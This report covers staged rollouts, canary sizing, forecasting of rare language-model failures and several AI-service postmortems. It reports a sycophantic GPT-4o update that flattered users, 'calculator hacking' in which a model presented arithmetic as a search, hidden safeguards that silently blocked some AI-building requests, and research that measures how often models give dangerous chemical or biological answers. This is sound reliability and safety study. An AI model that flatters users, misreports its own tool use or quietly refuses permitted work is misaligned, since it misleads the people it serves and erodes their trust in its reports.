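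Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. The change disrupted 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2026), both outages followed a change that reached the whole network within seconds. The company released software in stages, starting with its own staff and then free customers, but did not do the same for settings and data files. It has now built a system that releases most of these changes gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses changes that cause problems. Software that cannot read a new file keeps using the old one. Cloudflare expects the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic.

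Both companies wanted to keep up with attackers, but Cloudflare concluded that near-instant delivery is rarely necessary. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage in February 2026 to a change made under the same safety programme as its new process. The change automated a risky manual task.

### How many requests a canary needs

If a fault affects a share p of requests independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is:

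1 − (1 − p)^n

This reaches 95 percent when n is about 3 / p. The table applies the rule to a service with 100 million requests a day, where a 1 percent canary receives one million.

| Frequency of the fault | Requests needed | Time in the canary | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 26 seconds | 1,000,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
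| One in a million | 3 million | 3 days | 100 |
| One in 100 million | 300 million | 300 days | 1 |

Whether the three-day wait is worthwhile depends on how serious the fault is. A fault that produced a hundred sets of usable weapon instructions a day would justify the wait, but one that produced a hundred badly formatted answers a day hardly would.

These are minimum figures, because they assume the checks detect every faulty answer. If the checks detect only one in ten, the canary needs ten times as many requests. Requests also aren't fully independent. A customer's program may send 100,000 almost identical prompts, which test the model far less thoroughly than 100,000 different ones.

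A different calculation applies when the old version also fails often and the team wants to know whether the new one is worse. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks and a change lowers this to d percentage points less. The team compares two groups of equal size. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level). With both success rates written as fractions, q₁ and q₂, the number of tasks per group is about:

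7.85 × (q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)) / (q₁ − q₂)²

| Fall in task success | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,800 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,000 |

Detecting a fall one-third as large takes roughly nine times as many tasks. Someone must also judge whether each task succeeded, and grading mistakes make a fall harder to detect. If the grader is right 90 percent of the time, the three-point fall appears to be only 2.4 points, and the team needs about 6,200 tasks per group.

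Shadow testing can detect the three-point fall with fewer tasks because the team can run both versions on the same ones. If one version succeeds and the other fails on 10 percent of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough. This method works for questions that the team can replay, but not for an agent that has already changed the files it was working on.

If the success rate drops by ten percentage points on a tenth of the tasks, such as those in one programming language, the overall rate drops by only one point. Measuring that language separately makes the fault much easier to find, but checking many categories causes more false alarms. With 20 independent categories and a 5 percent false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

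### Looking at the results more than once

These sample sizes assume that the team checks the results once, at the end. In a real rollout, engineers check continuously and stop the rollout if the results look bad. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5 percent threshold, five equally spaced checks raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 14 percent, and ten raise it to about 19 percent.

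A sequential test allows for repeated checks. In one simple version, the team knows that the old success rate is 70 percent and wants to detect a fall to 67 percent. The score starts at 1. Each failed task multiplies it by 0.33/0.30, or 1.10, and each success multiplies it by 0.67/0.70, or about 0.96. The team rolls back if the score ever reaches 20. If the success rate hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team looks.

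If the true success rate has fallen to 67 percent, this test needs about 1,400 tasks on average. If it has fallen to 60 percent, the test needs about 250, so a serious fault ends the rollout early. The test assumes that the old success rate still applies, so if users start bringing harder tasks that week, the score will rise even though the new version is no worse. Comparing the canary with a control group running at the same time avoids this problem but takes more tasks.

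A 5 percent false-alarm rate is a research convention, and a rollout may need a different rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. A test with 80 percent power catches 40 of them and also stops about 48 of the 950 good changes, so more than half of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm takes an hour to investigate, but engineers may start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

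Microsoft's experience shows that automated checks can do much better than this when failures are easy to detect. In 2020, its engineers described Gandalf, a system that the Azure cloud service had used for more than 18 months. Because many rollouts run in Azure at once, Gandalf uses the time and location of signs of failure to work out which rollout probably caused them, then decides whether to stop it. For the software that runs customers' workloads, 92.4 percent of its alarms were correct and it missed no bad rollouts. For the software that manages those workloads, 94.9 percent of its alarms were correct and it caught 99.8 percent of bad rollouts.

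The second set of figures can include only the bad rollouts that somebody eventually identified. Gandalf's task is also easier than monitoring a language model, because a failed operation leaves a clear record, while a subtly wrong answer may leave none.

### Faults that staging misses

A staged rollout can miss faults that appear only at full load. Suppose a service runs at 90 percent utilisation and a new version needs 10 percent more computing per request. With 1 percent of traffic on the new version, utilisation rises to 90.1 percent and nobody notices. After full release it reaches 99 percent, and in the simple queueing model used earlier, the average request takes 11 times as long. Engineers can test how each canary machine performs by sending it as much traffic as it would get after full release, but this does not show how a shared database or cache will perform when every machine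 puts the same load on it.

A canary can miss faults that affect only users unlike those in it. If a fault affects only requests in Japanese and nobody in the canary writes Japanese, the canary won't reveal it, however long it runs. A random sample of users is more representative than staff or volunteers, but it may expose a critical user, such as a hospital, to a fault. Cloudflare starts some changes with free customers and moves more slowly with its most critical customers. This reduces the harm per exposed user, but free customers may not use the features that a fault affects.

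A staged rollout misses harm that appears only after the rollout ends. For example, a two-day soak cannot reveal a security hole that an AI assistant writes into a customer's code today and an attacker finds next spring. In the CrowdStrike case, the program with the missing 21st value passed through the company's staged process, became generally available on 28 February 2024 and did no harm for 142 days. Longer soaks are a poor defence against this kind of fault. Keeping the ability to roll back and testing the parts of a program that nobody has used yet usually takes fewer resources.

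A staged rollout can miss errors that its monitoring does not check for. During the November outage, some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of its traffic software, which did not crash. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots could have turned away real people. A canary on that version would have looked healthy if it monitored only failed requests.

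There are more examples from language models, including the drops in quality that Anthropic's canaries missed in August 2025. Another is calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The user may get the right answer and have no reason to complain. OpenAI's automated graders later found this in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so a canary of ordinary size would contain many cases without anyone reporting one.

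A staged rollout can miss a fault that appears only when two changes are combined. If each change goes to a separately chosen random 5 percent of users, only 0.25 percent of users receive both, and the fault affects one user in 20 within each canary group. Both changes may pass their checks and then fail for everybody once they are fully released. Ten simultaneous rollouts create 45 pairs of changes that could interact this way.

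Cloudflare's November outage began with a staged change. The company was updating its database gradually, and a query on it produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Each new file went to the whole network, so each run could break the service everywhere or repair it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. The gradual update made the fault harder to diagnose and didn't limit how far it spread, because the files themselves were not released in stages.

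### Estimating rare failures before release

Developers can start looking for faults before any user receives the change. OpenAI replays old conversations with the previous model's last answer removed, has the new model write a replacement, and uses another model to check it for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The predicted rates of misbehaviour typically differed from the later real rates by a factor of 1.5.

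In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used simulated deployment to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. On average, the simulation was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But it was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is useful because a team mostly needs a warning about changes.

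The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools behaved. The average error was also larger with a public collection of chats (a factor of 2.44) than with recent OpenAI traffic (a factor of 1.75), according to OpenAI.

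OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test set. A model's answers vary by chance, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the next attempt. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces a bad answer its elicitation probability. Even a test with no bad answers is informative, because some prompts have much higher elicitation probabilities than others.

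Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The method plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record highs and lows, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst prompt's score in a much larger set.

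In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. If the straight-line trend continues, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros in these odds. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce the bad answer one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one time in ten. A model that looked safe in the small test could therefore be easy to misuse in the large deployment.

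Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, all requesting information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

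Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than judging complete answers. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method's predictions of when some prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases. Jones and colleagues point out that a deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63 percent.

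The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mixture, and its forecasts can be too low if a small test contains too few rare prompts. In a later study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. They show that this happens when a kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for each substance from similar instructions, so their prompts probably varied less than real ones.

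Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that the worst cases follow the line from the small test, and they block training steps that would achieve this by making a prompt riskier. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible typically cut the error by a factor of 3.3. A developer would need much stronger evidence before relying on this for a dangerous capability, particularly for kinds of prompts that the training data also lacks.

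Very small elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by altering the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original model's rate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

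Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method on small open models and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct testing. They also asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once in its most predictable mode, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. That rose to 74 percent when counting questions that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random attempts. Some of the increase could come from errors by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of questions even if every answer were harmless.

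Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by slightly changing a model's weights. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the worst 5 percent of runs were off by more than about a factor of 16. The largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were as simple as a particular token appearing. Defining and recognising an agent's dangerous sequence of actions is much harder.

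These methods could also guide a rollout after it begins. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The team would then see the danger rising before the model gives its first harmful answer. But the forecasts assume that people do not adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers, an assumption that fails for determined attackers. This is one reason a developer may give a dangerous capability only to trusted users at first.

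## What happened when AI developers changed live systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of four episodes in which their own changes damaged live services. In the first, new monitoring software caused an outage. In the other three, the services kept running but gave worse answers.

### OpenAI's monitoring software, December 2024

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed software meant to make its services more reliable, but the software took most of them down. OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does work for users, such as running models. The new software was supposed to collect detailed measurements of the control planes.

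OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that every machine in a cluster began sending demanding queries to the control plane, and that each query took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per query is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines would then put 10,000 times as much load on its control plane as a test cluster of 50.

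OpenAI had tried the software on a test cluster the day before and found no problem. It had also checked that the software wouldn't take too much processing power or memory in any cluster, but it hadn't checked the load on the control planes.

A cache then hid the fault. Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a kind of address book that depends on the control plane. Each machine stored copies of recent addresses, so programs kept working until those copies expired over the next 20 minutes. OpenAI was monitoring the health of its services during the rollout but not that of the clusters, and the rollout continued.

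| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 pm | The rollout to live clusters begins |
| 3:13 pm | Automatic alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to notice, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 pm | The software is on every cluster |
| 3:40 pm | The outage is at its worst |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

Alerts fired three minutes before customers were affected, but rollback was slow because engineers needed the control planes to remove the software and could no longer access them under the overload. They tried three fixes at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the control planes' administrative interface, and adding servers to the control planes. Expired addresses made the problem worse because every machine had to look them up again. In some clusters, so many services downloaded files at once while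 restarting that engineers had to intervene manually.

OpenAI promised to release all infrastructure settings in phases and to monitor control planes as well as services. It also planned an emergency route into the control planes, a data plane that can run longer without them, and drills in which engineers deliberately release a bad change to see whether their systems detect it.

Rolling out the change in phases might not have been enough on its own. If engineers had paused for five minutes after the first large cluster, its services would probably still have looked healthy because the cached addresses had not yet expired, but after half an hour the cluster would have been visibly broken. Measuring the load on the control plane could have revealed the fault within minutes, making most of that extra waiting unnecessary.

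### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, combined several small improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, pleasing users even when that was bad for them. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One user reported that ChatGPT had backed a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

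OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked useful combined to cause the problem. During training, developers score a model's answers with reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI also believes the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

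The update did well in the automatic tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

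The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI says it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, among other things, and it had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings. A model trained this way will probably do well on a test that uses the same ratings. A larger or longer test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers' doubts did not come from these ratings, which made them more valuable than their small number suggests.

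The decision is still easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that went well. If one update in ten were bad, and testers felt uneasy about 80 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones, about three in four of the updates they doubted would be good. A company that cancelled all of them would therefore lose mostly good updates, but it could run further tests instead. For GPT-4o, a set of conversations that invited the model to flatter people might have shown within a day whether the testers were right.

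The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm, making it a cheap partial substitute for a standby copy of the old model. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

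OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early-access phase for some updates, and public notice of both small and large changes.

OpenAI was still adjusting ChatGPT's manner 18 months later. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to flatter less and answer more briefly. Infobae, citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. This time OpenAI had measured a decline before the public noticed one, and it released the update anyway. It published no comparable figures for flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the reduction in flattery justified the loss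 of accuracy.

### Anthropic's three bugs, August and September 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's serving system made some of Claude's answers worse in late summer 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when the system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. At first, the system misrouted only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

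On 29 August engineers made a routine load-balancing change that accidentally sent many more short requests to the same servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouted share was 16 percent. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. Users contradicted one another about whether anything was wrong, since many of them had no misrouted messages.

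Averages also hid the fault. If misrouted tasks succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 70, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points at first and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. A team would need about five million graded tasks in each group to detect the 0.08-point drop, according to the sample-size formula for rollouts.

Anthropic caused the second fault on 25 August by deploying incorrect settings to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. A user writing in English might see a Thai word in the answer, or obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

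The third fault was in the code that chooses each token.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

When Claude writes, its software keeps only the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability, and picks one at random, weighted by probability. To find this group, it has to sort the probabilities, which is awkward because the model is too large for one chip and runs on many.

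Anthropic saved time by using approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely ones, where they should hardly matter. But on TPUs, a bug made the operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the most likely token could be missing.

Suppose the right token has a probability of 90 percent and two alternatives have 6 and 4 percent. If the bug removes the right token, the software chooses between the other two with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The bug could remove a token with a large lead, whereas ordinary rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied.

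An earlier workaround had kept the bug hidden. Engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely token sometimes vanished when they ran the model in its most predictable mode. In August 2025 they traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, had converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely. In a simplified version, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.5012, and the next keeps only tokens that reach 0.5012. If the second step has rounded the top token's probability to 0.5000, it discards that token.

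In late August, engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k, and removing it let that bug reach users.

The bug was very hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

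While investigating, engineers found that the exact calculation was no longer too slow to use, and they switched to it even though it was slightly less efficient. Anthropic had kept the shortcut after most of the reason for it had gone. Teams could remove some of this risk with very little effort by checking from time to time how much their old optimisations still save.

### Why canaries and evaluations missed the bugs

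Anthropic had the usual safeguards. It ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try changes by hand, and released changes to small canary groups first.

The benchmarks were not sensitive enough. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it can still complete a test task after producing a bad token that a user would have noticed. A small decline in performance could also be hidden by the ordinary variation between test runs.

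Some tests also ran in the wrong place. A test on a correctly configured server can't detect that live requests are going to a different one. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The load-balancing change of 29 August was ordinary and did damage only because the routing fault already existed, so a test of that change alone could easily have passed.

Users noticed the faults, but engineers had trouble using their reports. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different types of chip. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which protected customers but made faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's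 load-balancing change.

Running Claude on several platforms made the bugs harder to diagnose, but it also limited the damage. Neither TPU bug affected customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 after three changes that were meant to make it faster or less wordy. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter delays on most tasks. It would also make users' allowances last longer. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program.

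This was a deliberate compromise, and it probably suited people with simple tasks. But users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed its decision on 7 April. Because the reversal required only a change of setting, the 34 days were mostly the time Anthropic took to reconsider.

The second change, on 26 March, concerned idle sessions. After a period of inactivity, the service discards a session's cached conversation and must process it all again when the user returns. To reduce the amount of text to process, Claude Code was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour.

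Because of a bug, the change deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept only its most recent block of reasoning, so it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. A cached conversation can be reused only up to the point where the new request differs from it, and each deletion created a difference, so the service had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

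The change had passed human and automated review and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One was a display change that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later had two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, review the faulty code with access to all the relevant files, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

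The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic did not report how many tasks the test contained. Confirming a drop of this size usually takes thousands of tasks, so the harm is plausible but its size is uncertain.

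The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like one general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or in its own use of the product. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some customers felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints, and at least one still distrusted the product after reading the explanation.

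Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It has also promised a soak period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less intelligent. The lessons of 2025 may have helped the company diagnose the faults of 2026. It says it could immediately rule out its API and inference system, and the faults were in the application built on top of them.

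### How often people find the fault before the monitors do

Microsoft has had similar trouble with detection. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the company's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024.

| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
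|---|---|---|
| Incidents that engineers or customers reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among automatic alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI missed more incidents and raised more false alarms, so making them more sensitive alone would not solve the problem. Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long. One likely reason is that the services were new. Of these services, 45.9 percent were still in development or preview, and many used monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024.

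Chen and colleagues also examined the most serious incidents by hand. About half involved slow or failing services, and 35.7 percent were failures to deploy models or other resources. Poor answers made up 10.7 percent, and faulty content filters another 3.8 percent. Silent degradation therefore accounted for a minority of incidents at Microsoft, and it probably explains only part of the difference in detection.

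Rollback ended 15.2 percent of the serious incidents. Bugs in code caused 21.5 percent, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent by repairing code, because reversing a change or improvising a fix was usually faster. Keeping an old version ready helps when a change caused the fault, but not when a GPU has worn out.

These figures come from one company, as do those in the later study of 156 inference incidents. Two researchers labelled the serious incidents in several rounds and kept the round in which they agreed most, so the categories may seem more clear-cut than they are.

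### What published postmortems leave out

Published postmortems are a biased sample of failures. Three of the four cases above concern the quality of answers, compared with about a tenth of Microsoft's serious incidents. A company is most likely to publish a long account when many customers have noticed a problem and engineers have found a cause they can explain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, but that it did in this case because of the scope and complexity of the bugs.

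Outside pressure may also affect how much a company explains. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first account of the sycophancy problem "relatively thin", and OpenAI published a much fuller one the same week. Anthropic's first notice about the 2025 bugs described a faulty rollout that had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's later postmortem covered six weeks and two more faults.

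Most incidents get a few lines on a status page. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an opening notice from 27 October, gives no cause. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, reports a fix within six minutes of the first notice but doesn't describe the fault. In April 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of a fall in quality, but no account as detailed appears to have followed by early December.

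Users' complaints can't replace an official explanation. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* describes an incident on 1 December 2026 that affected only the pages where customers check their usage. More than 80 percent of the problem reports on Downdetector at the time were about ChatGPT itself, although it was working.

Developers sometimes reduce quality on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against requests for help in building advanced language models, and did not warn users. The possible methods included altering the prompt or steering the model's behaviour directly, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). The safeguards affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, too little to move an average score, and an affected user could hardly have told them from a bug.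 Anthropic withdrew them after two days, on 10 June, and now shows a message when it blocks a request. In November its representative Edwin Arbus called the hidden measures a mistake but denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. He suggested that new complaints about unfinished tasks might arise because the model was too cautious.

Published cases also leave out the faulty changes that safeguards caught. If canaries stop 49 out of 50 faulty changes, the public may read only about the one that got through. The four cases can show how safeguards fail, but not how often. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that explains its failures will look worse than one that doesn't.

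### Which failures came from missing slack?

The December 2024 outage is the clearest of the four. The software reached every cluster in 29 minutes, too quickly for the fault to show first, and engineers had no separate way to remove it. An older OpenAI outage is a simpler example. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT*, database maintenance made both read replicas, the copies that answer queries, fail at the same time. Many requests failed for about three and a half hours, with a peak of 75 percent on ChatGPT. Attempts to start replacements in other regions didn't work. OpenAI promised to keep spare capacity running during future maintenance.

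A longer wait would have helped much less with GPT-4o or Anthropic's routing fault. Anthropic misrouted 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days before the load-balancing change. Those days were in effect a long soak period, yet nobody found the fault. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested with small groups first, but they weren't measuring what went wrong.

The Claude Code changes are harder to classify. Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts, which suggests it thinks more time would have helped, and a trial that followed long sessions might have exposed the caching bug. A broader set of tests was enough to expose the problem with the length limit. The lower effort setting worked as intended, but Anthropic misjudged what users wanted.

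Four of the eight changes in the table were apparently meant to make answers faster, cheaper or shorter. Such changes can still be sensible, since a program that appears frozen is also a failure. OpenAI's monitoring software and Anthropic's new token-selection code were meant to improve reliability or accuracy, but they also caused problems.

| Change | Purpose | First warning | Time from start to fix | Main gap |
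|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring software | Reliability | Automatic alerts after 22 minutes | 4 hours 47 minutes | No waits between clusters, no emergency access |
| GPT-4o update | Several small improvements | Testers' doubts before release | About 5 days | No test for sycophancy |
| Sonnet 4 misrouting | Apparently preparation for longer prompts | Users' complaints | 30 days until the fix began | No quality tests on live routing |
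| TPU settings | Apparently speed | Users' complaints | 8 days | No test for stray characters |
| Token-selection code | Accuracy | Users' complaints | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | Noisy tests, a bug hidden by an old repair |
| Lower default effort | Shorter delays | Users' complaints | 34 days | Misjudged what users wanted |
| Deleting old reasoning | Cheaper, faster resumption | Users' complaints | 15 days | Tests missed sessions left idle |
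| Length limit | Shorter answers | Users' complaints, then broader tests | 4 days | Too narrow a set of tests |

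## Does changing software faster make it less reliable?

Teams that deploy software often also tend to have fewer failed changes and recover faster, according to DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that has surveyed software professionals for over a decade and joined Google Cloud in 2018. This is the best evidence against responding to incidents like those above by releasing changes less often and checking each one for longer. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth.

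### What the surveys measure

DORA uses five measures. Three describe throughput, or how quickly changes reach users, and two describe instability.

| Measure | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from saving finished code to running it in production | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair | Throughput |
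| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair | Instability |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident | Instability |

Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered the 2025 survey in June and July. About 16 percent said their organisation deployed several times a day, and 24 percent said it deployed once a month or less. Thirty-eight percent reported a change fail rate above 16 percent.

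DORA then used cluster analysis to sort respondents into seven groups by how similarly they answered questions about performance, burnout and other matters. The two best groups, with 20 percent of respondents each, combined high throughput with low instability. Another 10 percent did badly on both. These groups fit DORA's claim, but a further 15 percent worked slowly and had very stable systems. Speed and stability often go together, but a team can be stable without being fast.

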